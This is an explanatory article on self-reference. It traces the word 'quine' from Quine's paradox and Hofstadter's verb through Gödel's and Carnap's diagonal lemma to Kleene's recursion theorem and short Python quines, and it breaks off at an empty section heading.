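# The origin of the word "quine": Quine's paradox, Hofstadter, and the theorems of Gödel, Carnap and Kleene

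## Quine's paradox and the verb "to quine"

A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code. It is named after the American philosopher and logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000), who did not coin the word. In 1962 Quine published an English sentence that refers to itself without using a phrase such as "this sentence". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took up the construction behind that sentence in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book on self-reference in logic, art and music, and turned Quine's name into a verb. To quine a phrase is to put the phrase in quotation marks in front of itself. In 1984 Hofstadter remarked of Quine, "He certainly didn't call it that!", a quotation found by a contributor to Wiktionary's *Talk:quine*.

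### Using a phrase and mentioning it

"Bachelors are often untidy" uses the word "bachelor" to talk about people, while "'Bachelor' has eight letters" mentions the word. The quotation marks make a name for a string of letters, and the sentence is about that string. The second example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also gives a test for telling the two apart. Replacing the word with a synonym normally works when a sentence uses the word, but fails in the second example because "unmarried man" does not have eight letters.

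If a quotation is a name, it can be the subject of a sentence, and some words turn out to be true of themselves. "Short" is short and "polysyllabic" is polysyllabic, but "long" is not long. These examples come from Quine's essay "Paradox", which *Scientific American* printed in 1962 and which Quine (1976) reprinted as "The Ways of Paradox" in *The Ways of Paradox and Other Essays*. They lead up to a puzzle that the German mathematician Kurt Grelling devised in 1908. The puzzle is whether the phrase "not true of self" is true of itself. If it is true of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is.

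### The liar paradox and the trouble with "this sentence"

Grelling's puzzle is related to the much older liar paradox. Epimenides, a Cretan of the sixth century BCE, said that Cretans always lie. This is not a paradox, since Epimenides may have been lying while some other Cretan told the truth. *Self-reference*, a set of logic lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, credits a sharper version to Eubulides of Miletus, a contemporary of Aristotle, in which someone says, "What I am now saying is false." Without the speaker, this becomes "This sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true.

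The usual reply to calling such a sentence neither true nor false is to replace it with "This sentence is not true", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* calls the strengthened liar. If the new sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true. But that is what it means, so it is true after all.

Quine's sentence blocks another way out of the paradox, which is to argue that "this sentence" refers to nothing. As Quine reports the argument, if the phrase referred to a sentence, one should be able to replace it with a quotation of that sentence. The replacement gives: "This sentence is false" is false. This longer sentence attributes falsity to the shorter one it quotes, not to itself, so the paradox disappears. In an earlier collection, *From a Logical Point of View*, Quine (1953) had put the same objection in terms of an infinite regress, in which each attempt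 to spell out the reference as a quotation leaves another reference to spell out.

If the protest is right, the liar paradox comes from pointing words such as "this", and a language without them would be safe. "This" is fairly easy to avoid. The logician Alfred Tarski's article in the June 1969 *Scientific American* includes a sentence in red ink stating that the sentence in red ink on that page is false. But this works only because of the words' position and colour, and the same words in black would not create a paradox. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the trick is therefore useless for logic, because the language of arithmetic cannot express facts about who said or printed what.

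Both versions use direct self-reference, in which a word like "this" or an address picks out the sentence. In indirect self-reference, a text describes how to build a text, and the result is the text that contains the description.

### Quine's sentence

The construction starts from nine words: "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation". To make the sentence:

1. Write the nine words inside quotation marks. They are now a name, and serve as the subject.
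2. After the closing mark, write the same nine words again without marks. They are now the predicate.

The result has eighteen words, nine of them mentioned and nine used. Whether it really is about itself takes a moment to check.

The subject names a string of nine words, which is only half of the sentence. According to the predicate, appending this string to its own quotation produces a falsehood. The result of appending it is the nine words in quotation marks followed by the same nine words without them, which is, letter for letter, the original sentence. The sentence therefore amounts to the claim that it is false, so it is false if that claim is right and true if the claim is wrong.

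The objection about "this sentence" does not apply here, because the quotation in the subject is finite and contains nothing that must be replaced with a further quotation.

The trick works because the instruction uses the quoted part, or template, twice, once with quotation marks and once without. A sentence cannot contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to be as long as the whole sentence, leaving no room for the predicate. The template avoids this problem because it only has to be half the sentence.

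The construction also works with properties other than falsehood. MIT OpenCourseWare replaces "a falsehood" with "a sentence with property P" in both halves and gets a sentence that is true if and only if it has property P, for any P. The liar paradox is the case where P is falsehood. Most other choices produce no paradox. Quine's essay ends with the choice "a non-theorem", which gives the English counterpart of a sentence that Kurt Gödel built in arithmetic.

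### Numbered levels of truth

Quine classes the paradox as an antinomy, a contradiction that follows by accepted ways of reasoning. Resolving it requires giving up a trusted part of that reasoning, in this case the ordinary use of "true" and "false".

Quine's remedy, which he takes from the work of Bertrand Russell and Tarski, is to add numbered subscripts to "true", "false" and "falsehood", giving true₀, true₁, true₂ and so on. Each of these words must have a higher subscript than any in the expression it is applied to. Anything that breaks this rule counts as meaningless rather than false.

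Under this rule the sentence needs "falsehood₀" in its quoted half and "falsehood₁" in its unquoted half. Appending the quoted phrase, which carries a 0, to its own quotation produces a string with "falsehood₀" in both halves. That string breaks the rule, so it is meaningless and therefore not false₁. But the numbered sentence amounts to the claim that the string is false₁. The numbered sentence is therefore false₂, and the reasoning stops there.

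The contradiction disappears because the numbered sentence no longer refers to itself. It contains a 0 and a 1, while the string it describes contains two 0s. Only words about truth need numbers, though, so a sentence of Quine's pattern can still refer to itself indirectly when it ascribes a property such as having eighteen words.

Quine considered numbering the word "true" less drastic than banning it altogether or refusing to apply it to any expression that contains it, but he admitted that all three depart sharply from ordinary usage and that "each resort is desperate". He offered a hopeful comparison with Zeno's argument that Achilles can never overtake the tortoise. That argument must have been a real antinomy in Zeno's day, before anyone had the idea that infinitely many intervals can add up to a finite one. Perhaps the numbers on "true" will look as natural to readers in A.D. 4000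 as that idea does now.

### The pronoun and the quotation marks

The word "its" refers to the subject of the sentence, the nine-word phrase in quotation marks. No word in the sentence refers to the whole eighteen-word sentence. A reader who suspects that "its" makes the sentence refer to itself is therefore at best half right, because the pronoun refers only to a part of the sentence, though that part is a copy of the words that contain the pronoun.

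Even the pronoun "its" is dispensable. MIT OpenCourseWare remarks that everyday speech uses pronouns for much the same purpose as mathematics uses variables, and "its" in Quine's phrase stands for whatever phrase is the subject. A notation that builds this slot into the operation needs no pronoun. The logician Raymond Smullyan constructed one in a 1957 article, "Languages in Which Self Reference Is Possible", reproduced in facsimile in *Reflexivity*, a source-book on self-reference (Bartlett 1992). Smullyan defines the norm of an expression as the expression followed by its own quotation, which is Quine's operation in reverse order. In English it gives the sentence: W contains the norm of "W contains the norm of". Here W is any set of expressions, and the sentence is true exactly when it belongs to W.

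Smullyan then reduces this to a toy language in which stars serve as quotation marks and the letter N abbreviates "the norm of". The expression `*N*` names the letter N, so `N*N*` names the norm of N. The norm of N is N followed by its own quotation, which is `N*N*`, so the expression names itself without using "its" or "this". If φ is a predicate sign, `φN*φN*` is a full sentence, true exactly when that same sentence has the property that φ stands for. Self-reference therefore does not seem to require a pronoun.

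The quotation marks are harder to clear. In 1989 Michael Ernst, an undergraduate at MIT, noticed that the ordinary rules for them lead to a contradiction without any help from truth or falsehood. Futility Closet's *Ernst's Paradox* goes through the argument. Start with a nonsense string:

`b' appended to 'a`

It means nothing, but it is a string of symbols, and any string has a quotation. Put a mark at each end:

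`'b' appended to 'a'`

By the rule for quotation, this second line names the nonsense string. But it is also a good English description of what you get by writing "b" after "a", which is `ab`. One expression thus names two different strings, one that begins with b and one that begins with a. The number of letters that come before the named string's first letter in the alphabet is therefore both 1 and 0.

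Ernst pointed this out to the philosopher George Boolos, who was teaching a course on paradox and infinity, and Boolos sent it on to Quine. Quine wrote back delighted, but "unable to cope with it, even when I have stopped laughing". According to Ernst's web page for the unpublished term paper *Self-reference in English* (1989), Boolos later wrote the idea up without Ernst's knowledge as "Quotational Ambiguity" (1995), named it "Ernst's Paradox", and refused a request for co-authorship.

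The nine-word phrase in Quine's sentence contains no quotation marks, so the sentence has one opening mark and one closing mark, which can be paired in only one way. Boolos thought the sentence might be ambiguous, since ordinary notation does not fix which quotation mark goes with which, but that seems too severe for the sentence by itself. Ambiguity becomes a risk when somebody quotes the whole sentence, including its marks, to discuss whether it is true.

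Ernst suggested resolving the ambiguity with two kinds of quotation marks, syntactic and semantic. Boolos let the length of the outer marks depend on the marks inside, so that the outer pair can always be identified, even when the string contains an odd number of quotation marks. Such marks distinguish the two readings of Ernst's line, and Quine's construction still works.

### Hofstadter's verb

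*Gödel, Escher, Bach* alternates chapters with dialogues between Achilles and the Tortoise, characters whom Hofstadter borrowed from Lewis Carroll and, at one further remove, from Zeno. The dialogue "Air on G's String" gives Quine's sentence a shorter form:

> "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

Appending a phrase to its quotation is the same as preceding the phrase by its quotation, so the logic is unchanged. The dialogue then names this operation in Quine's honour. Wiktionary has an example from Hofstadter's 1984 article, in which quining "is a sentence with no subject" produces: "is a sentence with no subject" is a sentence with no subject. The result is false because the quotation has become its subject. The new verb shortens the liar sentence to eight words: "yields falsehood when quined" yields falsehood when quined.

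The dialogue also has a fill-in-the-blank argument, which makes it plainer than Quine's essay does why the sentence has to come out as it does. Take the frame

> \_\_\_\_, when quined, yields a Tortoise's love song.

Filling the blank with a phrase in quotation marks gives a sentence, P. P is about another sentence, Q, which you get by quining the phrase, rather than about the phrase itself. For example, if the phrase is "is a sentence with no subject", then P is the statement that this phrase, when quined, yields a Tortoise's love song, while Q is the very different sentence from the previous paragraph.

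P and Q are the same only when the phrase in the blank is "when quined, yields a Tortoise's love song". Both sentences begin with the phrase in quotation marks, but Q then repeats the phrase without them, while P always continues with "when quined, yields a Tortoise's love song". P is still about Q, but Q is now P, so the sentence describes itself as a love song of the Tortoise's. This is not a paradox, because the description can be true or false without contradiction.

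The verb saw modest use. In 2014 Wiktionary's contributors collected examples of it, including a newsgroup post about Bob Dylan's album *"Love And Theft"*, whose title includes the quotation marks. One contributor objected that most of the examples came straight after a reference to the work that had defined the word, and doubted that the verb had entered the language.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made another verb from the same surname, unrelated to quotation. To quine something in his sense is to deny that it exists or matters when it is obviously real or important. The title of his essay "Quining Qualia", on the felt qualities of experience, uses the verb this way.

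### Versions older than 1962

The essay in *Scientific American* made the sentence famous, but Quine had printed a clumsier version years before in *From a Logical Point of View*. There the quoted half is "does not produce a true statement when appended to its own quotation", and the unquoted half drops the "not". Appending the quoted half to its own quotation therefore produces the sentence's denial, so the sentence in effect claims that its own denial is true. That is enough for a contradiction, but the later version reaches one more directly by making the halves identical.

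The tidier form was in print by March 1957. Smullyan introduces the norm as a construction "much like one due to Quine", and a footnote gives Quine's sentence with the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its quotation". This phrase omits "a" and "own", which makes it slightly closer to Hofstadter's wording than the version in the 1962 essay, but the resemblance does not establish where Hofstadter found it.

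In *From a Logical Point of View*, Quine observes that Gödel's theorem on the incompleteness of arithmetic follows by an argument along the lines of the paradox. He cites chapter 7 of his textbook *Mathematical Logic*, first published in 1940, for that form of the argument. ProofWiki's *Book:Willard Van Orman Quine/Mathematical Logic/Revised Edition* lists the contents of the 1951 edition, in which chapter 7, on syntax, ends with the sections "Protosyntax Self-Applied" and "Incompleteness". This is good evidence that Quine had the formal argument well before the English sentence became famous, but not that the sentence was in the textbook.

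Quine was not the only one to look for a way to do this in words. Judging by its subtitle, *Goedelian Sentences: A Non-Numerical Approach* (Findlay, 1942), a seven-page discussion in *Mind*, tried to restate Gödel's construction without numbers at least twenty years before Quine's essay. The title does not show whether Findlay's method was the same as Quine's.

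## Gödel's sentence and Carnap's diagonal lemma

Replacing "a falsehood" with "a non-theorem" in both halves of Quine's sentence removes the paradox. A theorem of a theory is a sentence that follows from the theory's axioms by its rules of proof. The new sentence is true if and only if it is not a theorem, so it can be true or false without contradiction. If it is true, the theory fails to prove a truth. If it is false, it is a theorem, so the theory proves a falsehood and is, in Quine's word, "bankrupt".

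In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence of this kind that is purely about whole numbers. The language of arithmetic has no quotation marks and no word for "theorem", so Gödel first needed a way to name formulas and describe proofs using numbers alone.

### Gödel numbering

Hofstadter's version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* gives each symbol of formal arithmetic a three-digit code. The variable a is 262, the equals sign is 111, zero is 666, and S, which means "the number after", is 123. The formula a=a therefore has the code, or Gödel number, 262,111,262.

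In this notation the numeral for 2 is SS0. Putting it in place of a turns the formula into SS0=SS0, whose code is 123,123,666,111,123,123,666. A clerk could get the new code from the old one by replacing and moving blocks of digits, without knowing what any symbol means. These steps are arithmetic, because they can be done by multiplying and dividing by powers of 1,000 and adding the results. The fact that the second formula results from putting the numeral for 2 into the first is therefore also a fact about three numbers, the two codes and 2, and a formula of arithmetic can express it.

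Other codings work equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the essential requirement is that one can pass mechanically from an expression to its code and back. Proofs get codes too, because a proof is a list of formulas. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can also express the relation "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y", written Prf(x, y). Prov(y) is short for "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)", which means that y is the code of a theorem. In his historical notes *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, the philosopher Peter Smith counts 45 stages in Gödel's own demonstration that the proof relation is computable in the required way.

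### The diagonal lemma

Let φ(x) be any formula with one variable, expressing some property of numbers. Write ⌜ψ⌝ for the numeral of the code of a sentence ψ, and ↔ for "if and only if". The diagonal lemma states that, for every such φ, a strong enough theory has a sentence ψ for which it proves

ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).

The proof depends on a function d. If a formula has code n, replacing its variable with the numeral for n produces a formula with code d(n). Hofstadter calls this operation arithmoquining, because it gives a formula its own number the way quining gives a phrase its own quotation. Arithmoquining a=a replaces each a with a zero preceded by 262,111,262 copies of S. The result is a true equation whose code has 1,572,667,581 digits.

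The theory must be strong enough to calculate d. That is, it must have a formula for "y = d(x)" and, for each particular n, it must prove which number d(n) is and that no other number will do. The proof then takes six steps:

1. Let θ(x) be the formula "there is a y such that y = d(x) and φ(y)", or in short "d(x) has property φ".
2. Like any other formula, θ(x) has a code. Call it t.
3. Let ψ be θ(t), the sentence that results from putting the numeral for t in place of x.
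4. To find d(t), take the formula with code t, which is θ(x), and put the numeral for t in place of x. This gives θ(t), which is ψ. So d(t) is the code of ψ.
5. Step 4 is a calculation with particular numbers, so the theory can reproduce it. It proves that ⌜ψ⌝ is the one and only y for which y = d(t).
6. Written out, ψ is "there is a y such that y = d(t) and φ(y)". Since the theory proves that this y is ⌜ψ⌝, it proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).

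Step 3 isn't circular, though it can look as if ψ had to exist before anyone could write it down. The formula θ(x) is complete before ψ exists, and its code t goes into it only afterwards. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) makes the same point in a remark on its own version of the proof.

Each part of the proof has a counterpart in Hofstadter's eight-word version of the liar sentence, "yields falsehood when quined" yields falsehood when quined:

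| Part | English | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Template | the phrase "yields falsehood when quined" | the formula θ(x) |
| Name of the template | the phrase in quotation marks | the numeral for t |
| Whole sentence | the quotation followed by the phrase | ψ, which is θ(t) |
| What the sentence describes | the result of quining the phrase | the formula with code d(t) |

In both columns, the last two rows are the same sentence. The columns differ mainly in where the name goes. English puts the quotation in front of the phrase, while arithmetic puts the numeral wherever the variable x stands.

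The numeral in ψ is the numeral for t, not for the code of ψ. Under Hofstadter's coding, a sentence cannot contain the numeral for its own code c, because that numeral contains c copies of S. The sentence's code would then have more than 3c digits and be far larger than c. The same obstacle prevents an English sentence from containing a full quotation of itself, and the template avoids it in the same way.

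Logicians have found the proof easy to check, but several dislike it. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (Salehi 2020) collects their complaints. Vann McGee wrote in 2002 that the lemma "has a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone". Henryk Kotlarski thought it very intuitive in natural language but highly unintuitive in formal theories. That is a fair description, and a good reason to learn Quine's sentence first, because θ(x) is an obvious formula to write down for someone who already knows that sentence.

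### How strong is strong enough?

The proof needs little arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, the usual minimum, has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and no induction principle. It fails to prove many simple generalisations, but it can prove the results of calculations with particular numbers, which is what step 5 requires.

Addition alone is not enough for Gödel's construction. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the whole numbers under addition, is complete, meaning that for every sentence in its language it proves either the sentence or its negation.

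In *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, Salehi (2022) shows the lemma failing in a weak language that has addition and a symbol for negating a coded sentence but no multiplication. A machine can decide which sentences of this language are true, so the coding can depend on their truth. Salehi gives every true sentence an even number and every false sentence an odd one. If φ is "is odd", the lemma requires a sentence that is true if and only if its code is odd, but no such sentence exists under this coding.

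The lemma therefore requires both mechanical coding and a theory that can express how substituting a number into a formula changes the formula's code.

### The first incompleteness theorem

Let T be a theory that contains Robinson arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. Taking "is not provable in T" as φ, the lemma gives a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝),

where ¬ means "not". This is the arithmetical counterpart of Quine's "non-theorem" sentence.

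Suppose first that T proves G. The proof has a code, and T proves that this number codes a proof of G, so T proves Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence, T also proves ¬G, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

This also shows that G is true if T is consistent, because G is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of G. "True but unprovable" always means unprovable in T. Adding G to T as an axiom gives a theory that proves G trivially but has a different unprovable sentence of its own.

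It remains to show that T does not prove ¬G, which requires more than consistency. Suppose T proves ¬G. By the equivalence, T then proves that some number codes a proof of G. But if T is consistent, no number does, and T also proves this for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on individually.

That is bizarre but not a contradiction, because no finite proof can combine all the infinitely many individual denials. Gödel ruled it out with the extra assumption that T is ω-consistent, which means that T never does this. Consistency alone does not guarantee ω-consistency. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference Lemma* points out that adding ¬G to a consistent T produces a theory that is still consistent but not ω-consistent.

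In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by choosing a different φ. Rosser's sentence R is equivalent to the claim that, for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code. Each half of the argument now needs only a finite search:

- Suppose T proves R, by a proof with code k. Then T proves that some number below k codes a proof of ¬R. If T is consistent there is no such number, and T can confirm this by checking the numbers below k one at a time. So T contradicts itself.
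- Suppose T proves ¬R, by a proof with code k. Then T proves that R has a proof with no proof of ¬R below it. The code of that proof of R cannot be larger than k, because k itself codes a proof of ¬R. But T can check every number up to k and confirm that none codes a proof of R, so again it contradicts itself.

With Rosser's improvement, the first incompleteness theorem holds for every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic and has mechanically checkable proofs. The language of any such theory contains a sentence that the theory neither proves nor disproves.

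### Falsehood instead of unprovability

Putting Quine's word "falsehood" back into the construction gives another theorem. Suppose that some formula of arithmetic expressed "is the code of a true sentence". Applying the lemma with its negation as φ would produce a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. No such sentence exists, so no formula of arithmetic expresses truth in arithmetic. Tarski published this result in 1933.

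It also leads to incompleteness by a shorter route. Arithmetic can express "is provable in T" but not "is true", so provability in T and truth differ. If everything T proves is true, then T cannot prove every truth. In a later letter that Smith quotes, Gödel called the undefinability of truth "the true reason for the existence of undecidable propositions" in systems containing arithmetic, and added that he had not stated it explicitly in 1931.

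Conversely, Salehi derives a version of the diagonal lemma from Tarski's theorem. For any formula φ, the theorem implies that ¬φ does not express truth, so some sentence ψ differs in truth value from ¬φ(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code of ψ. This ψ therefore has the same truth value as φ(⌜ψ⌝), so ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝) is true.

This argument removes much of the mystery, but it does not identify the sentence, and it shows only that the equivalence is true, not that any theory proves it. Salehi calls this weaker result the semantic diagonal lemma, as opposed to the syntactic one proved in six steps above.

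### Gödel in 1931 and Carnap in 1934

The distinction between true and provable equivalence matters for deciding who discovered the lemma. The lemma is not in Gödel's 1931 paper, which builds one sentence for one property. According to Smith, the paper argues for incompleteness twice, first informally and then officially.

The informal argument starts with a list of every formula that has one variable. One condition on a number n is that the nth formula, applied to n, is not provable. If the qth formula on the list expresses this condition, applying it to q gives a sentence that is true if and only if it is not provable. The argument assumes that everything the theory proves is true.

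In the official argument, Gödel replaces that assumption with ω-consistency and writes out the formula in full. He takes the formula "no x is the code of a proof of the formula with code d(y)", finds its code p, and replaces y with the numeral for p. These are the steps of the lemma's proof, but only for unprovability. Gödel did not even state that the theory proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). Smith finds it "a little odd" that this neat formulation was still missing from Gödel's 1934 lectures at Princeton.

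Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, generalised the result to other properties in the same year. His book *The Logical Syntax of Language* has a section called "Syntactical Sentences which Refer to Themselves", followed by one on "Irresoluble Sentences", meaning sentences that a system can neither prove nor refute. Gödel credited Carnap with the general result in a footnote to the Princeton lectures. Carnap may also be responsible for the word "diagonal". In a grid with a row for each formula on Gödel's list and a column for each number, applying the nth formula to n picks out the diagonal, as in Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite collections are larger than others. According to *More on the Diagonal* (2013), a post on a computer science blog, Carnap rather than Gödel drew a strong connection between Cantor's argument and incompleteness.

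According to Smith, Carnap did not prove the modern lemma. Carnap shows that for every φ there is a sentence ψ that is true if and only if φ(⌜ψ⌝) is true, but does not claim that the theory proves the equivalence. His argument for incompleteness, which comes next in the book, fits this reading, since he assumes that everything provable is true and never mentions ω-consistency. Smith also looked for the provable version later in the book and did not find it.

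In July 2012 Smith asked a logicians' mailing list who had first stated the provable version. Deutsch (2012), in *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)*, suggested that it follows from Carnap's version by the completeness theorem. After briefly withdrawing the suggestion, Deutsch concluded that Carnap "did indeed prove the diagonal lemma as we know it" and may just have left out this last step.

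Deutsch's first retraction looks right. The completeness theorem guarantees a proof of any sentence that is true in every structure satisfying the axioms. Carnap's equivalence is about truth in one structure, the ordinary whole numbers, and truth there does not guarantee a proof, as Gödel's own G shows. Step 5 closes this gap by carrying out the calculation of d(t) within the theory itself. Smith agrees that this is a very small step from what Carnap had, but Carnap did not take it.

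The usual name therefore gives Carnap slightly more credit than he is due. Salehi lists the result as "(Gödel-)Carnap's Diagonal Lemma", dates it to 1934 and cites Gödel's footnote. That label is fair for the general construction, but the provable form in modern textbooks is a later refinement.

### Equivalence is weaker than self-reference

People often describe G as a sentence that says of itself that it is unprovable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about this description. The lemma guarantees only that ψ and φ(⌜ψ⌝) provably have the same truth value. They are different sentences with different codes, and the lemma does not make them the same in meaning.

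A sentence can meet the lemma's condition without being about itself. Let φ be "is provable in T" and let ψ be 0=0. T proves 0=0 and also proves that 0=0 is provable in T, so it proves that the two statements are equivalent. The sentence 0=0 therefore meets the condition, although it is about zero.

Unprovability has an example too. Let Con be the arithmetic sentence stating that T has no proof of 0=1, which amounts to saying that T is consistent. If T contains somewhat more than Robinson arithmetic, it proves that Con and G are equivalent. (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from the first because a consistent T that proved Con would also prove G.) So T also proves that Con is equivalent to the unprovability of Con in T, even though Con is about proofs of 0=1 and was not constructed by putting a formula's code into that formula.

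The sentence built in the six steps has a better claim to be about itself because of its construction, not because of the equivalence that the lemma states. It contains the numeral for t and a description of what to do with t, and following that description gives the code of the sentence itself. This is indirect self-reference in the same sense as in Quine's English sentence.

Some formal languages allow a closer approach to direct self-reference. A term is an expression that names a number, such as "7 × 12". If the language has a symbol for the function d, or enough other symbols for operations on numbers, a sentence can contain a term whose value is the sentence's own code. The strong diagonal lemma is the claim that there is such a term for every φ. Whether it holds depends on the language and on the coding. *Self-reference Upfront* (2020) examines strong monotonicity, a restriction on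 codings that prevents any sentence from containing the standard numeral for its own code. The paper still constructs a coding that obeys the restriction and satisfies the strong lemma, because a sentence can name its code with a term other than the standard numeral.

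## Kleene's recursion theorem and programs called quines

Gödel had to build quotation and substitution out of arithmetic, but programming languages have both built in. A program can store program text as a string (a sequence of characters in quotation marks) and can insert one string into another. This makes a program that prints its own text much easier to write than Gödel's sentence. It still needs a template, because a program, like a sentence, cannot contain a full quotation of itself.

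### A quine in one line of Python

This is a complete program in the language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first instruction, up to the second semicolon, gives the name `c` to the 21 characters between the quotation marks. This string is the template. The second instruction prints `c % c`.

A percent sign after a string tells Python to copy the string and fill in its marked places with whatever comes after the sign. Here the template is on both sides, so Python fills in the template with the template. It contains two marks. `%r` means "put the value here, with quotation marks around it", and `%%` means "put one percent sign here". Python goes through the template from left to right:

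| Part of the template | What Python prints |
|---|---|
| `c = ` | `c = ` |
| `%r` | `'c = %r; print(c %% c)'` |
| `; print(c ` | `; print(c ` |
| `%%` | `%` |
| ` c)` | ` c)` |

Joined together, the right-hand column is the program, all 41 characters of it. (Python also prints a line break at the end, so the file needs one too if the copy is to be exact.)

The template therefore appears in the output twice, once in quotation marks as data and once without them as code. Python goes through the template only once, so it leaves the `%r` inside the inserted string unchanged and avoids an infinite regress.

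The two halves of this program differ, unlike those of Quine's sentence. The template has `%%` where the code has `%`, and `%r` where the code has the quoted template. The program still works because it only needs a mechanical way to get from the template to the code.

### What counts as cheating

A program can print its own text more easily by opening the file that contains it. On a Unix system, the six characters `cat $0` do this. Programmers regard it as cheating, because the operating system supplies the text and the program needs no description of itself. It also fails when the file is missing, for example when someone has compiled the program and moved it to another machine.

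The rule is older than the word "quine". Bratley and Millo (1972), in *Self-Reproducing Programs*, required that the copy be exact and that the program neither read data files nor depend on how a particular computer represents characters internally.

They also dismissed languages that make the task trivial. In an invented language called L, any string of characters is a program that prints itself, so self-reproduction is "not merely possible, but indeed inevitable". In many real languages, an empty file is a valid program that prints nothing, and so prints itself. An empty file won a prize for the "worst abuse of the rules" in the 1994 International Obfuscated C Code Contest.

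The third condition is less widely observed today than the second. A quine in C that Cool Jargon of the Day's *quine* calls a classic prints its quotation marks as character number 34. That number gives a quotation mark only on machines that use ASCII or a compatible character code, so Bratley and Millo's rules would exclude the program.

### The recursion theorem

In 1938 the American logician Stephen Cole Kleene proved the second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can carry out any computation on its own text, including printing it. Let g(p, x) be any computable procedure whose first input, p, is the text of a program. The theorem states that there is a program e that, on every input x, produces the same answer as g(e, x), or runs forever if g(e, x) does.

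The proof has four steps:

1. For any program y that takes two inputs, let s(y) be the program that takes one input x and runs y on the pair (y, x). Writing s(y) is mechanical. It only requires putting a quotation of y into a fixed frame, without running y.
2. Let v be a program that, given the pair (y, x), works out the text s(y) and then does what g(s(y), x) does. Such a program exists because both s and g are computable.
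3. Let e be s(v).
4. By step 1, running e on x means running v on the pair (v, x). By step 2, v then does what g(s(v), x) does. Since s(v) is e, this is g(e, x).

The program v is the template, and e contains it twice, as the program to run and as that program's input. As in the proof of the diagonal lemma, the construction is not circular, because v is complete before e is built.

To get a quine, let g(e, x) = e. The theorem then gives a program that outputs its own text, whatever the input. A quine is supposed to take no input, but the same proof works without x.

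According to Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Kleene stated the theorem without a title and proved it in the last two lines of a section of a short note. On the next page he used it to study notations for infinite ordinal numbers, which continue the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on past the finite numbers, and he did not discuss self-printing programs.

Like the proof of the diagonal lemma, the proof has a reputation for being too short and tricky. When some students asked Kleene how he found it, he said he had just "fiddled around" with the assumption behind s, that one can mechanically fix one of a program's inputs in advance. Moschovakis suspects that Kleene was being facetious and that similar results in the lambda calculus, an older formal system for describing functions, may have guided him.

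The first of the eighteen applications that Moschovakis discusses is a self-reproducing Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For any alphabet of at least three symbols, some Turing machine writes its own description when started on a blank tape. Proving this takes slightly more care than the Python version, because a machine may leave stray symbols on the tape after its answer. Moschovakis therefore lets g(e) be the description of a tidied version of e, which gives the same answer as e and leaves the rest of the tape blank. The theorem provides an e that outputs the description of its tidied version. The tidied version gives the same answer, so it outputs its own description.

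Textbooks often use another form of the theorem, usually credited to the logician Hartley Rogers. It states that for any computable procedure f that turns every program into some program, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form to derive quines. If f turns a text into a program that prints that text, then f(e) prints the text of e, and so does e itself. Each form of the theorem follows fairly easily from the other, but Kleene's own proof does not need an interpreter, a program that can run any other program from its text. His proof therefore also works in some limited languages that cannot express their own interpreter.

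### Programs that use their own text

The theorem is more useful when g does something with e other than print it. The following Python program prints its own length, which is 61 characters:

```
c='c=%r; src=c%%c; print(len(src))'; src=c%c; print(len(src))
```

The middle instruction, `src=c%c`, builds the program's full text and stores it under the name `src`. It corresponds to e = s(v) in the proof. The last instruction corresponds to g, and the programmer can replace it with anything, as long as the template changes to match. For example, the program could search its own text for a word, compress it or send it to another program.

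*A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) notes that the theorem guarantees quines but is "unfortunately not how you program a quine", since the programmer has to carry out the construction by hand. In Python, the steps are short. The instruction `src=c%c` plays the role of s, and most of the remaining effort goes into getting the quotation marks and percent signs right.

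*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) lists a self-recognising program among the theorem's applications. Let g(e, x) be 1 if x is the same text as e, and 0 otherwise. The resulting program outputs 1 when its input is its own text and 0 for any other input.

The same work explains why the result is called the recursion theorem. A recursive procedure is one that calls itself. For example, it can compute the factorial of 3 as 3 times the factorial of 2, and continue down to the factorial of 0, which is 1. Turing machines have no built-in way to call themselves, but the theorem shows that they can still do this. Suppose g(e, x) is 1 if x is 0, and otherwise x times the result of running program e on x − 1. By the theorem, some program e outputs g(e, x) for every input x, so it computes factorials. It calls itself by building its own text and passing it to an interpreter.

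This freedom does not bring back the liar paradox. Suppose g(e, x) runs e on x and adds 1 to the result. The e that the theorem provides would then have to give, on any input, an answer 1 greater than its own answer. No number is 1 greater than itself, but there is no contradiction, because e keeps running itself forever and never gives an answer.

A contradiction does follow if we also assume that some program H can always tell whether a given program will stop on a given input. Let g(e, x) run H on e and x, then run forever if H predicts that e will stop on x, and stop if H predicts that it won't. The resulting program always does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot exist. This is Alan Turing's 1936 theorem on the halting problem.

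### Self-reproducing programs before the word "quine"

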